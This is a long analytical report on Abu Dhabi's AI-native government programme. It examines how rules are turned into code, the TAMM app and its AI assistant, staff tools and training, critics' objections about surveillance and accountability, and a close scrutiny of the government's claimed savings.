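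Building experts did much of the difficult work in that experiment. Before any model wrote code, they had to set out each rule as an unambiguous series of steps and label the examples. Even then, a simple requirement that a parking space be 2.4 metres wide and 4.8 metres long caused trouble, because the space can be measured in several ways and a column may stick out into it. Computing cost about $4.59 per rule with the best model, so the experts' time is likely to be the main expense for a government doing this.

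Models can also miss conditions about time. *Code-as-Auditor* (Kim, Kwack and colleagues, 2026) describes a Korean agency that passed 170 million facial images to outside companies in June 2020 and disclosed this on its website in October 2021. A language model concluded that the agency had complied with privacy law because it had disclosed the transfer. But the law required people to be able to look up the information at any time, and for 16 months they could not. The paper's method converts the law into code, then checks who, what, when and where for each condition. It caught the mistake, and across three European and Korean laws it scored 3.1 to 12.3 points higher than competing methods on a 100-point measure of accuracy.

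Bae's study deals with the more awkward problem of checking whether the code is right. Researchers usually grade it against their own reading of the law, so a program can score well by repeating their mistakes. Bae instead checked against 10,901 yearly reports in which Korean companies stated whether they counted as small or medium-sized. Bae's hand-written rule matched 83–86% of them at first. Adding one temporary provision, which let some firms keep their old status until March 2018, raised this to 89–90%. The provision was in the supplementary clauses at the end of a decree, so someone coding only the main text would have missed it.

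Bae cites an Australian experiment in which even legally trained coders produced different versions of the Copyright Act unless they had first agreed on the key terms. Expert review is therefore necessary but not enough. *Can Legislation Be Made Machine-Readable in PROLEG?* (2026) describes a workflow in which a language model drafts the rules and experts correct them. ADAFSA could add a check like Bae's by running its coded rules on past import applications and comparing the results with what inspectors decided. The inspectors will sometimes have been wrong, but every disagreement would be worth examining.

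DGE does not appear to have published an accuracy rate for the food pilot or said how it tests the rules. None of the experiments above used Arabic regulations, which Abu Dhabi would have to convert. The results suggest that a current model can convert a clear, numerical rule very well if people give it good test cases, but that vague or scattered rules still need a lot of expert attention.

### Tools for officials' own work

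Most government employees use more ordinary AI than the systems that check import permits. On 6 July 2026 the Department of Government Enablement (2026) announced that it had given Microsoft 365 Copilot to 26,000 civil servants in 27 government entities, adding to 9,000 existing licences for a total of 35,000. Copilot is an assistant inside Microsoft's office software that can draft a letter, summarise a long email thread or find a figure in a spreadsheet. Some licence holders may not use it, and trials elsewhere have tried to measure whether such tools save time.

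Staff can also build their own tools. In October 2025 the Department of Government Enablement (2025) launched "AI-in-a-box", which lets employees create AI applications without writing code. It was made with the software company UnifyApps and was meant to reach all entities by the second quarter of 2026, serving 50,000 employees. If the whole workforce is 50,000, about 70% now have Copilot. The July 2026 announcement did not mention AI-in-a-box, but it described an "AI Factory" for developing AI tools across government, with a target of more than 1,000 agents for tasks such as processing documents, handling questions from the public and analysing policy.

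This target, like the one for 200 AI solutions, counts small tools the same as large ones. An employee might build a simple agent in an afternoon with no-code software, and the government would reach its target if one employee in fifty did so. Keeping track of the agents could be harder than building them, because when a regulation changes, someone has to find every agent that relies on the old version, including those whose creators have changed jobs.

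The software for purchasing and hiring is more specialised. Inception, part of G42, provides it under a partnership that the Department of Government Enablement (2026) announced in February. Lootah calls the approach "domain rewiring", in which officials take a whole area of work and ask how they would design it today with AI. DGE expects about 25 of its 200 or more planned AI uses to be in procurement and at least 10 in human resources.

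In procurement, the software is meant to register suppliers, place repetitive orders, help draft requests for proposals and advise staff during negotiations. Repetitive orders, such as those for printer paper, are a sensible place to start because they take little judgement and mistakes are easy to fix. Advice in a negotiation is harder to evaluate, because nobody knows what price the government would have got without it.

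The hiring software supports Mawaheb, the government's platform for matching Emiratis with jobs. Its matching engine uses data on who was hired and who stayed to adjust its recommendations over time. This is a very different approach from Machine-Readable Government. When a candidate ranks low, the reason may be a pattern in earlier outcomes rather than a written rule. Some of those patterns will be misleading. People leave jobs because of bad managers as well as bad matches, and if employers used to overlook a certain kind of applicant, the system could learn to do the same.

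### Staff training

Officials told Caixin Global (2025) that AI skills are now mandatory for the government's workforce. Gulf News reported that 20,000 employees would be trained by the end of 2026, while CairoScene reported in October 2026 that 23,000 would be trained by 2027, in a programme developed with OpenAI, Microsoft and Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence. Both figures could be right if they refer to different stages of the same programme.

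Both numbers are well below the 35,000 employees with Copilot licences. The Copilot rollout has its own training and certification, so the gap may not mean that 12,000 or more people are using it untrained. DGE has also arranged cybersecurity courses with AWS, Amazon's cloud business, and data management courses with Oracle, a database company.

DGE does not appear to have said what employees must do to earn a Copilot certificate. Writing a good prompt is easy to teach and test, but a better exam for officials who will approve permits might be to find a few mistakes in a set of AI assessments, such as a 41-day-old health certificate that the software has accepted as valid.

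## The case for the programme and the main objections

The leaders of the Department of Government Enablement (DGE) and their critics rarely answer each other directly. The leaders mostly argue about time and the critics about power or law, so a reader could agree with both. Other people don't object to the aims but doubt that the programme is as new as its name suggests.

### The government's case

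Phones warn their owners about low storage, and banking apps flag odd spending. In *How government can continue serving Abu Dhabi's growing, savvy population effectively*, DGE chairman Al Kuttab (2025) asked why governments "still expect you to remember when your driving licence expires". The question is fair, since the government issued the licence and has the date on file. In Fast Company Middle East's *His Excellency Ahmed Tamim Hisham Al Kuttab on the future of AI*, he similarly asked why people must repeatedly prove who they are to their own government.

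In *How AI can deliver a new era of government access and trust*, Al Kuttab (2026) argued that putting a form online isn't enough, because the resident still has to find it, fill it in and meet the deadline. He proposed "anticipatory government" instead. Once the health system had verified a birth, for example, the other authorities would issue documents and arrange support without the parents applying for anything. He added the condition that "the right safeguards are in place", and many of the disagreements below are about whether they are.

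Al Hassan also argues from fairness. In MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *Abu Dhabi's AI-Native Governance*, she called every unnecessary trip to a government centre "a tax" that falls hardest on working parents, small business owners and others with several responsibilities. A manager can often leave work for an hour to sign something, while a shopkeeper may have to close the shop. She also called frictionless government one of the most powerful ways any nation has to promote social equity. That is probably too strong, since the shopkeeper might gain much more from cheaper rent or childcare, but she seems right about who benefits most from not having to queue.

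DGE's leaders expect officials to benefit as well. Al Kuttab argues that when software handles standard applications, civil servants can concentrate on cases that need empathy, cultural understanding or creative problem-solving. DGE calls this division of labour "co-cognition". It only works if the government keeps the staff whose routine work the software has taken over, and a treasury looking for savings might cut their jobs instead.

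DGE's leaders think people will come to trust software that has worked well for a while. Al Hassan told Rashid that trust comes "because we've proven time and time again that we can deliver". Al Askar points instead to the rule that an agency cannot close a report of a broken streetlight until the resident confirms the repair. "So you as a customer have the power," he told Axios.

*The UAE is on a journey* (2026), an editorial in The National, supports a similar federal plan partly as an experiment. It calls the two-year timetable for AI agents ambitious but welcomes the chance to see "what works and what doesn't". This is a decent argument for moving early, as long as someone publishes the failures.

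### What research on paperwork adds

The best academic support for DGE's case comes from work on "administrative burden", a term that the public policy scholars Pamela Herd and Donald Moynihan coined for the difficulty of dealing with the state. *Administrative Burden* (Moynihan, Herd and Harvey, 2014) divides it into three costs. Learning costs are the effort of finding out that a service exists and who qualifies for it. Compliance costs are the time and effort spent on forms, documents and queues. Psychological costs include stress, stigma and the loss of autonomy people can feel when an office controls something they need.

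Even highly educated people can struggle with government forms. Moynihan said in the Ford School of Public Policy's *Rebuilding state capacity for inclusive economic transformation* that he had once looked at a stack of American immigration forms and realised he did not know how to complete them, despite having a doctorate in public administration.

The theory's main claim is that these burdens keep people from getting what the law entitles them to. Herd and Moynihan (2018), in *Administrative Burden*, compared American programmes by the share of eligible people who receive them. Social Security, which nearly all older Americans can claim, reaches almost everyone eligible. Food stamps, for which applicants must prove a low income, reached about 65%, and unemployment insurance between 30% and 60%.

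Those gaps could also arise because some eligible people do not want the help or need it only briefly. The experiments are more convincing. In one, researchers helped low-income families complete the student financial aid form, and college enrolment rose by 29%. The aid had not changed, so the form must have been stopping some students.

Governments can respond by dropping a requirement or by doing the work themselves. Herd and Moynihan's example of the second approach is a tax return that the government fills in. Employers and banks already report most people's income, so the tax authority could calculate the bill for an estimated 40% of American taxpayers and ask them to confirm it. Herd and Moynihan cite an estimate that this would save taxpayers 225 million hours and $2 billion. Their argument is very close to Al Kuttab's about the driving licence, though it doesn't mention language models.

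The theory fits Abu Dhabi less well than it first appears. Herd and Moynihan mostly study help that people fail to get, while DGE's favourite example is car registration, which the state requires of drivers. Forgetting to register can be expensive, but the driver doesn't miss out on a benefit. Disability cards are a better match. Lootah says AutoGov already handles their renewal, according to Fast Company Middle East's *Inside Abu Dhabi’s race to build an AI-native government*. A disabled person who misses the deadline presumably risks losing the support the card brings. DGE would make a stronger case by emphasising disability cards over car registration.

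The design also differs from pre-filled tax returns, where taxpayers see the figures and can reject them before anything happens. Al Hassan describes giving consent once and then forgetting about it, which saves more effort but removes the chance to notice a mistake beforehand. The research supports moving paperwork from people to the state, but it gives much less support for also removing the final check, particularly when that check takes ten seconds.

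### The objection from power

Human rights groups and scholars of authoritarian government mainly worry that a government could use people's records against them. A government that keeps its promises has shown that it is competent, but not necessarily that it will refrain from such misuse.

Critics argue that the data needed for effortless services could also be used for surveillance. To renew a car's registration automatically, the government has to know who owns the car, whether they have insurance and what fines they owe. To respond to a birth or a new job before anyone applies, it has to keep watching for births and new jobs. Once the databases are linked, an official with the right access could use the same connections to build a profile of a journalist or a union organiser without collecting anything new.

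Linked records also make it easier to put pressure on someone. Foreign residents need a valid visa to stay in the country, and Arab Center Washington DC's *The Landscape of Surveillance in the Gulf* puts migrant workers at 88% of the UAE's residents. If one system handles a person's visa, trade licence and car, delaying a few renewals could seriously harm them without an arrest or a public accusation.

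Herd and Moynihan's history describes American officials using paperwork in this way in the 1930s. The United States had an annual quota of 26,000 to 27,000 places for German immigrants, but most went unused in the years before 1938, even though Jews were desperate to leave Germany. American policymakers kept Jewish refugees out without an open ban by demanding police records, proof of money and other documents that the refugees could not safely obtain.

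Automation could make this kind of obstruction harder to spot, because a deliberate delay and a technical fault may look the same on a phone. The TAMM helpline told Chloe Wilson, the traveller stopped over her visa, that her record was being updated. Nothing suggests that the delay was deliberate, but a resident whom the government wanted to keep in the country might hear the same explanation.

Any government could misuse linked records in these ways. The critics think the danger is greater in Abu Dhabi because residents cannot vote the government out. The Bertelsmann Transformation Index's *United Arab Emirates* (2026) calls the country "a federal absolute monarchy" and finds no significant shift towards democracy. Even a sincere promise not to misuse the records would therefore depend on the current rulers and their successors choosing to keep it.

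Few of these critics write about TAMM itself. An exception is The Next Web's *Abu Dhabi already runs its government on AI*, which calls an app of this kind "a convenience and a surveillance system at once". The article relies on Axios's interviews and offers no evidence that police or security agencies use TAMM's data. *The Gulf’s Smart City Future is Built on Total Surveillance*, by the campaign group European Centre for Democracy and Human Rights (ECDHR), also mentions the AI-native plan and argues that governments are repurposing smart-city infrastructure for policing and social control. But it attributes Abu Dhabi's plan to "the Emirati government", and its main example is a police camera network in Dubai, which has its own government. Falcon Eye, the Abu Dhabi camera system described in ADHRB's *The Rise of AI Surveillance in the UAE*, would be a closer example.

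Most of the scholarship covers the wider region. Beidollahkhani, in *AI-Driven Authoritarianism in the Middle East*, studies Iran, Saudi Arabia and the UAE and argues that AI changes the relationship between rulers and society as well as making the state more efficient. *Securitising AI* finds that AI helps Gulf governments appear modern and legitimate, and also gives them a technology of control. On this reading, a popular app is part of the problem because it makes the rest of the system easier to accept. Toukan (2025), in *The Gulf’s AI Rise and the Risk of Entrenching Authoritarianism*, thinks it is too early to judge how well the Gulf's AI rules work, but worries that they are mostly non-binding in countries with a record of using technology to silence opponents.

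Al Kuttab anticipated some of these objections, writing that some people might "argue that this is all about control". He replied that government can use population data to provide a better service, as a navigation app does with traffic data. The comparison works for planning, since a government deciding where to build a school can count children without identifying any of them. It doesn't extend to AutoGov, which has to know whose licence is about to expire. A navigation app also has no power to fine or deport people, and they can delete it.

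Al Hassan accepts that AI will reinforce existing power structures if governments wait, but says that teaching some 25,000 employees to understand the technology will create a workforce able to "challenge it, question it, and direct it". This could well stop a few specialists from dominating the civil service. But the critics worry about the government's power over residents, which better training might increase.

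The critics' argument also has a gap, because AD Connect linked the databases before AutoGov existed, and a security agency wouldn't need AutoGov to look someone up. Cancelling the automatic renewals might therefore offer little protection. AI does make it easier to search millions of records, including those of people nobody had a reason to investigate. How much the service programme adds to that ability depends on who has access to its data, which public descriptions of TAMM don't make clear.

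### The objection from public law

Lawyers have a different worry, which would apply equally to a well-intentioned elected government. Public law governs how the state may treat people. When an official refuses a permit, the usual expectation is that a law allows the refusal, the official gives reasons, someone is responsible for the decision, and the applicant can appeal. Automation can unintentionally weaken each of these safeguards.

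One legal objection is that a programmer who gives a vague regulation a precise meaning can end up imposing a condition that no lawmaker approved. Updates to a language model raise a similar problem. An application that passed in March could fail in April under the same regulation because the new model interprets a document differently. An agency would normally have to announce a change of policy, but it may not think of a software update as one.

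Abu Dhabi has its best answer on the second requirement, giving reasons, because the AI in the food import pilot links its findings to exact clauses, as CairoScene reported. The links help less when a clause calls for judgement.

Responsibility is a harder problem. Officials keep the final decision in the pilot, but an official who has seen 300 correct assessments in a row will be tempted to approve the next one without reading it. The official is then formally responsible for a decision that the software made in practice. Lootah told Fast Company Middle East that a human is always "in the loop", and gave phone and video support and home visits as examples. These are useful forms of customer support, but the lawyers are asking whether someone with the authority to change the outcome looked at the case, and support staff on the phone may not have that authority.

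Decisions are particularly hard to appeal when services run in the background, because there may be no formal decision to challenge. Suppose AutoGov fails to renew a trade licence because it has matched the owner to someone else's unpaid fine. Nobody has formally refused the renewal, so the owner may receive no letter or reasons, may have no date from which the appeal period runs, and might learn of the problem from an inspector. DGE could fix this fairly easily by treating every failed renewal as a decision, with a notice and a named office to contact.

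DGE's leaders agree with much of this in principle. Al Kuttab's 2026 essay says that public institutions must remain responsible where rights, health, liberty or material outcomes are at stake, and that governments must be able to ask what data shaped a recommendation and how someone can challenge or correct the result. A public lawyer would accept most of this but ask which court or regulator enforces it. The Oxford Institute of Technology and Justice describes the UAE's guidelines on developing and using AI as general and non-binding, so a resident probably couldn't win a case by showing that an agency had ignored them. ECDHR says that AI systems in the UAE operate with no independent audit and no procedure for challenging an algorithm's errors. It makes that claim in a discussion of policing and criminal justice, so it doesn't establish that someone whose food permit is rejected has no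 way to challenge the decision.

Some of the programme's sympathisers share the concern. Islam Abdul Karim, a regional head at the technology company Yango Group, praised Abu Dhabi's infrastructure to Fast Company Middle East but said that technology "is progressing faster than the institutional frameworks required to govern it". An article in The National (2025) supporting the UAE's approach to AI warned of a future in which "power is left unaccountable", but proposed that the country lead by example and not "wait to be regulated". Scott (2026), in *The UAE is leading the charge*, reported that only 26% of public officials implementing AI understand their own government's ethical framework for it. The figure comes from research by Apolitical, which Scott co-founded. That research was global, so the figure may not describe Abu Dhabi.

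Democracies haven't solved the problem of accountability either, since an election can remove a minister but doesn't tell an applicant why software rejected a form. *Trump promised to drain the swamp. AI is making it unfireable* (2026), an opinion article in the Washington Examiner, reports that the US government listed 3,611 uses of AI in April 2026 and argues that automation makes a bureaucracy harder to hold to account.

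Fixing the problems the lawyers raise would not satisfy the human rights groups. A system that identifies everyone correctly, cites the right clause and answers appeals within a week would be a great success in administrative law, but it would also help a government enforce a bad law very effectively.

### The doubt about the label

Some critics doubt that "AI-native" describes anything new. Scott once had a similar doubt about the UAE. When she first attended the World Governments Summit in Dubai nearly a decade ago, she thought it stronger on "flashy vision" than on the dull work of carrying it out. Many people also dismissed the country's appointment of an AI minister in 2017 as a gimmick. Scott has since changed her mind because she saw action follow the announcements. Her judgement deserves some weight, although Apolitical isn't a detached observer because it works with a Dubai government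 innovation centre.

However, delivering on a promise doesn't show that AI did the work. The Department of Government Enablement (2025) calls AutoGov "self-learning", but ordinary software could probably do most of its work. In 2005, California started a pilot called ReadyReturn, which sent some taxpayers returns pre-filled with data the state already had. Using existing data to do some of the user's paperwork is most of what AutoGov promises.

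The government replies that "AI-native" refers to how officials design a service, not to the software inside it. An article in The National (2026), written from the UAE's side, distinguishes a government that uses AI, which digitises what exists, from one that is "designed for AI", which asks what should exist. Al Kuttab's example of "AI-native thinking" is the driving licence. Rather than just digitise the renewal form, DGE asked why people had to keep proving their identity.

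The question is a good one, but the answer is a digital identity and linked records, neither of which needs AI. Some tax offices worked this way twenty years ago, so it doesn't set an AI-native government apart. A better example would be a task that older technology couldn't do, such as checking a messy import application against a regulation, but Abu Dhabi has only one pilot of that kind so far.

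Lootah himself told Yovchev that getting more than 40 entities to work together is "primarily organisational before it is technical". Lewis (2026) argues similarly in *AI in government* that rigid hierarchies and excessive caution are bigger obstacles in the United States than a lack of tools. If they're right, Abu Dhabi's most important step may have been to give one department the power to connect everyone else's systems, which would have been worth doing even without AI.

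The evidence is also open to doubt, because nearly all the reported results come from DGE or companies that work with it, and the descriptions of those results are inconsistent. Officials have variously given about 95% as the share of routine inquiries that the assistant resolves, of requests that pass through "AI-enabled channels" and of transactions completed autonomously. These are different measures, since a payment made through a chat window has passed through an AI-enabled channel even if the AI did almost nothing.

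The distinction between language models and shared records matters to a finance minister deciding what to buy, because a government that needs shared records could waste a great deal of money on language models. It matters little to a resident who just wants to register a car. It should also make some critics more careful, since anyone who takes the "AI-native" label at face value may fear an all-seeing AI when the actual risk is an ordinary database that too many people are allowed to search.

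### Where the positions part

Hardly anyone defends needless paperwork, and DGE's leaders say they want human accountability as much as the lawyers do. The real disagreements are over five questions.

1. Does the programme save people time and effort, and how much of the saving comes from AI? DGE's leaders rest their case on this, and the sceptics want figures from someone else.
2. Who can see the data, and can residents refuse? The objection from power is much weaker if security agencies have no access to service records and people can opt out without losing anything.
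3. What happens when the system is wrong? Al Kuttab's principles promise accountability and a way to correct mistakes, but a resident needs a notice, a person with authority and a deadline.
4. How far does Abu Dhabi depend on outside suppliers? Lootah says TAMM's critical data sit inside the UAE and under its law. Ahmed Galal of Dell, which sells computing equipment to governments, told Fast Company Middle East that sovereignty also depends on who controls the data and how fast an organisation can respond when something fails.
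5. Could other governments copy it? DGE offers its experience as a set of lessons, while Axios and The Next Web think the programme depends on a ruling family that can impose changes no democracy could.

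## Does it save people time and effort?

Al Kuttab, DGE's chairman, wants people to judge AI by the time it saves them. In November 2026 Rasheed quoted him as "measuring AI against something everyone values: time". This is a good measure, and TAMM as a whole almost certainly saves time, since renewing a licence on a phone is quicker than driving to an office. It is much less clear whether the AI does, because most of the saving seems to have come before the app had any AI.

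### The headline figures

Nearly all the numbers come from the Department of Government Enablement (DGE). The main sources are its review of 2025, a press briefing on 14 August 2026 that Gulf News' *Unified platform drives instant services, high satisfaction and major cost savings* covers in detail, and Lootah's October interview with Yovchev. For comparison, Al Shouk (2025) reported figures from Al Askar, TAMM's director general, in May 2025.

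| | May 2025 | January 2026 | August 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Users | 3.2 million | 3.8 million | 4.6 million | More than 4.5 million |
| Transactions a year | 12.7 million | Not given | More than 18 million | More than 17 million |
| Visits avoided a year | Not given | More than 36 million | More than 45 million | Not given |
| Customer satisfaction | Not given | 92.5% | 94.6% | Not given |
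| Credited to AI or automation | Not given | 95% of requests | 97% of AI-channel interactions | 96% of transactions |

TAMM has more users than Abu Dhabi has residents (about 4.1 million, many of them children). The user count could still be correct, because businesses and visitors can register and people who have left the emirate may still have accounts. The August data also included a figure of three million active users, which is a better guide to how many people rely on the app, although DGE did not say how recently someone must have used it to count as active.

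The 55.5 million transactions reported for TAMM are probably a running total, since that many would take about three years at 18 million a year. Bayoumi, who covered the August briefing for *Emarat Al Youm*, reported the figure as the count since the start of the year. Gulf News reported it for the first half of 2026, which would make TAMM seem six times busier than it is.

Agencies had completed 46 million of those 55.5 million transactions. The other 9.5 million could be applications that agencies rejected or are still processing, or that customers abandoned. DGE gave no breakdown, so it is unclear how many people lost time on applications they didn't finish. Among the completed transactions, 35 million finished immediately, four million within a day and seven million took longer. About 85% finished within a day, a little below the 90% that Al Askar had claimed in January.

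### What "95% through AI" counts

DGE's best-known claim is that TAMM "resolves 95 per cent of requests through AI". The 95% is probably a share of the requests that people send to TAMM's AI assistant, not of all the government's work. DGE's entry for an international prize, which the UN's telecommunications agency published as ITU's *TAMM AI Assistant*, describes the assistant as managing 95% of incoming requests by itself and leaving the rest to human agents. The August data also fit this reading, with 2.89% of the AI channel's interactions going on to a human.

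But a request that never reaches a human hasn't necessarily been resolved. If someone asks about a visa, gets a useless answer and closes the app, the conversation would still count as one without a transfer, unless DGE checks what happened next. The August data list 12.1 million messages in 7.4 million conversations, an average of 1.6 messages each, which is enough to find out when a service centre closes but not to get through a complicated application.

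Users' opinions of the assistant are also more mixed than the 95% suggests. Gulf News reported that 78.3% of its ratings were positive and 21.7% negative. The same data included a satisfaction rate of 93.96%, with no explanation of how the two measures differ. People with a complaint may be more likely to leave a rating, so the share of negative ratings is not a reliable estimate of how often the assistant fails, but it does make a 97% success rate hard to believe.

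Lootah gave a different figure again in October, saying that 96% of more than 17 million yearly transactions were "completed autonomously". This could mean that AI did the work, that no official was involved, or that the customer managed without help. It is very unlikely that AI did the work, because the August breakdown lists 54.98 million digital transactions, 325,800 in person and only 187,400 "assisted by artificial intelligence", or about one in 300. It is possible that no official was involved, but 15% of completed transactions took more than a day, and at least some of those were presumably waiting for an official. Self-service fits the figures best.

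DGE also claimed in January that the assistant had completed more than 1.9 million service cases in conversation. That would be about a ninth of one year's transactions, though DGE did not say what period the cases cover. Seven months later, the August data showed only 180,000 transactions and 37,000 payments through the assistant, across 115 of TAMM's 1,199 services. A "case" therefore probably includes questions and pothole reports as well as finished applications.

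The 180,000 figure is the best available estimate of how often a language model has helped someone complete government business through TAMM. It's a respectable start for an assistant launched in October 2024, though far below 95% of any relevant total. It may leave out AutoGov renewals, since DGE could be counting those as ordinary digital transactions.

### Two and a half visits per transaction

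The most important claim for residents is that TAMM saves them trips to government offices. DGE said in January that it avoids more than 36 million visits a year, and in August that it avoids more than 45 million. The August figure works out to 2.5 visits per transaction, or 11 a year for every resident, including children. That average per transaction seems high, because although some services, such as car registration, used to take several trips, simpler ones, such as paying a parking fine, did not.

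The ratio suggests that DGE may be multiplying transactions by a fixed number of visits. In its prize entry, DGE claimed 25 million avoided visits at about the time when Welsch put TAMM's traffic at more than 10 million transactions a year, which is also about 2.5 visits per transaction. If DGE does use a fixed number, the reported benefit will grow whenever people use the app more, even if none of them would otherwise have gone to an office.

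The working hours seem to come from the same calculation. In August DGE said TAMM saved the government 7.5 million working hours a year, which is exactly ten minutes for each of the 45 million visits. The prize entry's 25 million visits and "4 million+" hours also come to about ten minutes each, and in both years the paper saved is close to two and a half sheets per visit. The method is unpublished, so this is a guess, but it fits two sets of figures more than a year apart. The reported savings in time, travel and paper may all come from a single count of transactions multiplied by different constants.

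Multiplying by constants is reasonable if the constants are right, but this calculation assumes that everyone would otherwise queue. Queuing had largely disappeared before the digital strategy began. Abu Dhabi's transport authority alone handled 15.7 million transactions in 2022, and 99.98% of its transactions were online, according to Zawya. The Department of Municipalities and Transport reported that Abu Dhabi City Municipality completed 99% of its transactions digitally in early 2024, months before TAMM had an AI assistant. Without TAMM, many of these customers would have used a different website.

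Hammad Hanif Pasha, the IT consultant who renewed his car registration through the app, told Welsch, "I haven't been in a government building in four or five years." This is good evidence that digital services save trips. But Pasha was speaking about the previous version of TAMM, whose assistant was still new, so nearly all of those years came before the assistant was introduced.

A smaller number in DGE's January review is more believable. The department credited a programme to simplify services with 400,000 fewer visits to service centres and 23% fewer steps. It gave no dates or baseline, but the 400,000 at least sounds like a fall in visits that people used to make. That is about 1% of the 36 million figure in the same document.

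The savings per person have the same weakness. The Emirati news site 24.ae (2026) reported official figures of nine visits and 12 hours saved per user each year. The 4.6 million users made 18 million transactions, or about four each, so each transaction would have to save about three hours on average. Applying for a marriage licence through the system might save that much time, but paying a utility bill would not if the person already paid it online.

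### Savings in money and staff time

DGE estimates that TAMM saves the government 722.8 million dirhams a year, about 17% of the strategy's average annual cost. Dividing the savings by the 7.5 million hours gives 96 dirhams an hour, a reasonable price for an official's time, so the estimate may largely be the value of those hours rather than a separate saving. If so, the government saves cash only where it employs fewer people or has them do work it would otherwise have paid for. The hours are equivalent to roughly 4,000 full-time jobs, and DGE has not explained how officials now use that time.

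Most of this saving also predates the strategy's results. The prize entry from early 2025 already put avoided costs at 520 million dirhams a year, so the increase since then is about 200 million. GovStack's 2023 profile of TAMM attributed more than $170 million (about 620 million dirhams) in government savings to the data exchange between agencies, but gave no time period.

The prize entry gives a claimed saving of 133 million dirhams for the AI assistant alone, from automating 256,000 hours of agents' work. That is about 520 dirhams an hour, more than five times the 96 dirhams an hour for the platform as a whole. At the platform's rate, the saving would be about 25 million dirhams. DGE may have included other costs, such as office space or contracts with call centres. The entry also describes the hours as "projected", so they may be a forecast.

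Another forecast seems to have been later presented as a result. When TAMM 3.0 came out in 2024, Al Askar told Gulf News that "you can save 100,000 hours of work a month". The remark followed a comment about using AI to gather requirements for new products, so it seems to have been about the people building services more than the people using them. *Abu Dhabi Digital Government · TAMM*, a page on the government's Invest with Abu Dhabi site for investors, now advertises 100,000 hours saved each month through "AI delivery". The page labels the number an estimate but doesn't state who estimated it or how.

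### AI tools, GDP and jobs

On 30 September 2025 the Department of Government Enablement (DGE) announced that it had deployed "over 100" AI uses across more than 40 entities. In February 2026, when it announced its deal with Inception, it put the number at "more than 100". Lootah gave Yovchev the same number in October and said more than 200 others were in development. These figures are only minimums, so the total could have risen from 101 to 190 between the two announcements, or hardly moved. The target is more than 200 by the end of 2027. DGE could show the actual change by publishing a list with launch dates, as the US government does with its own inventory.

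Few of these tools have measured results. Lootah says AI detects incidents on the road network in three seconds per camera, but drivers benefit only if someone clears the hazard sooner or fewer people crash. Doctors see a patient's history and predicted risks on screen, which could prevent expensive complications. Rashid said it is too early to know how much money or how many hospital visits this has saved. A health system with pooled records is well placed to find out by comparing patients whose doctors had the predictions with similar patients whose doctors did not.

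The wider economic forecasts are even harder to check. In January 2026, DGE repeated its forecasts that the plan would add 24 billion dirhams to GDP and create 5,000 jobs, still without giving a method or reporting any progress. Abu Dhabi's GDP is about 1.2 trillion dirhams a year, so if the 24 billion is a three-year total, it comes to about 0.7% of GDP a year. Nobody could spot a change of that size in an economy that moves with the price of oil, so without a published model, nobody can show whether the GDP forecast was right, even afterwards.

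The strategy's purpose isn't to create jobs, and 13 billion dirhams for 5,000 jobs would be a terrible price, at 2.6 million dirhams each. The jobs figure compares more awkwardly with the 7.5 million working hours that TAMM is supposed to save. If DGE cut jobs to match those hours, it would lose nearly as many posts as the strategy is meant to create. If it keeps everyone, much of the 722.8 million dirhams isn't a cash saving. DGE could reasonably do either, or move people to other work, but it can't count the full benefit of both.

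### Ratings, prizes and rankings

Customer satisfaction rose from 78% in 2022 to 94.5%, and 24.ae reported that the lower figure dates from before TAMM integrated AI. Other things also changed over those four years, including the number of services and the people using them. The municipality's satisfaction rate was already above 90% in early 2024. According to GovStack, the scores come from data that TAMM generates. They may well be accurate for people who finish a transaction, but people who give up and get help elsewhere probably aren't surveyed.

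In the August data, TAMM's "service recovery index" was 68.7%, far below its other ratings, and DGE deserves some credit for releasing it. DGE did not define the index, but companies usually use the term for how well they put things right after a failure. If DGE means the same thing, TAMM satisfies most people when it works, but considerably fewer of those who run into a problem.

App store ratings are at least outside DGE's control. In October 2026, TAMM had 4.6 stars out of five from more than 18,000 reviews on Apple's store and 4.5 from about 17,900 on Google's, which are very good scores for a government app. But the reviewers are less than 1% of registered users, and developers can choose when to ask for a rating, often just after something has gone well.

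TAMM's most prestigious award is a 2025 prize from the World Summit on the Information Society (WSIS), a UN process on digital development. The Department of Government Enablement (2025) said the prize named TAMM "the world's best eGovernment project". The ITU runs the contest, and entrants write their own submissions. In 2025 an expert group cut 973 entries to 360, according to ITU's *WSIS Prizes 2025 Nominees' Ceremony*, and an online vote followed.

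Under the rules in ITU's *Voting Phase*, registered members of a WSIS platform could vote for one project in each of 18 categories, but not for their own. Their main information about each project was a description of 150 to 200 words, which ITU advised entrants to make "attractive" to voters. Digital Watch's *WSIS Prizes Champions’ Ceremony* (2025) puts the total at two million votes. ITU explains that the five projects with the most votes in each category went back to the experts, who chose a winner based on scale and impact.

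Experts judged the entries twice, so the prize didn't depend only on votes, although the Department of Government Enablement credited "a global voting process". But an entry needed a lot of votes to reach the final round, which favours organisations that can mobilise supporters. The rules also don't mention auditing anyone's figures, so the experts who picked TAMM may have been looking at the same 25 million avoided visits and 95% of requests. If the prize was awarded partly on those claims, it isn't independent evidence for them.

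The UN's E-Government Survey is more systematic, but it doesn't measure TAMM. It scores whole countries on online services, telecommunications and human capital, and the UAE came 11th in the 2024 edition. A separate city index covers the most populous city in each country, which in the UAE is Dubai. Both indexes mostly measure whether services exist online, and neither measures how long people take to use them. There seems to be no public audit of TAMM's savings and no independent survey of its users. Edelman's survey measured trust rather than time or effort saved.

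### Trials of AI tools in other governments

Other governments have tested the narrower claim that assistants such as Microsoft 365 Copilot save civil servants time. Their results are directly relevant to the 35,000 Copilot licences in Abu Dhabi.

The largest British trial gave Copilot to 20,000 employees in 12 government organisations from October to December 2024. The UK's Government Digital Service reported in 2025 that users saved an average of 26 minutes a day, and 82% did not want to go back to working without it. Users estimated these savings themselves. Most people don't know how long a task would have taken them otherwise, and they tend to forget the time they spent correcting the result.

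The Department for Business and Trade looked more closely at a pilot with 1,000 licences over the same three months. Its evaluators used diaries and interviews, and watched people with and without Copilot do the same tasks. Copilot users summarised reports faster and better, and were slightly quicker with emails. They made slides about seven minutes faster, but the slides were worse, and their data analysis in Excel was slower and less accurate. The evaluators found no robust evidence that the time saved had made the department more productive, though measuring that was not their main aim.

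A later evaluation at the Department for Work and Pensions compared 1,716 users with 2,535 colleagues who had no licence, and estimated a saving of 19 minutes a day. The comparison group makes this estimate more convincing than the cross-government trial's, but it still relied on what staff said about their own work, and people who get a licence may differ from people who don't.

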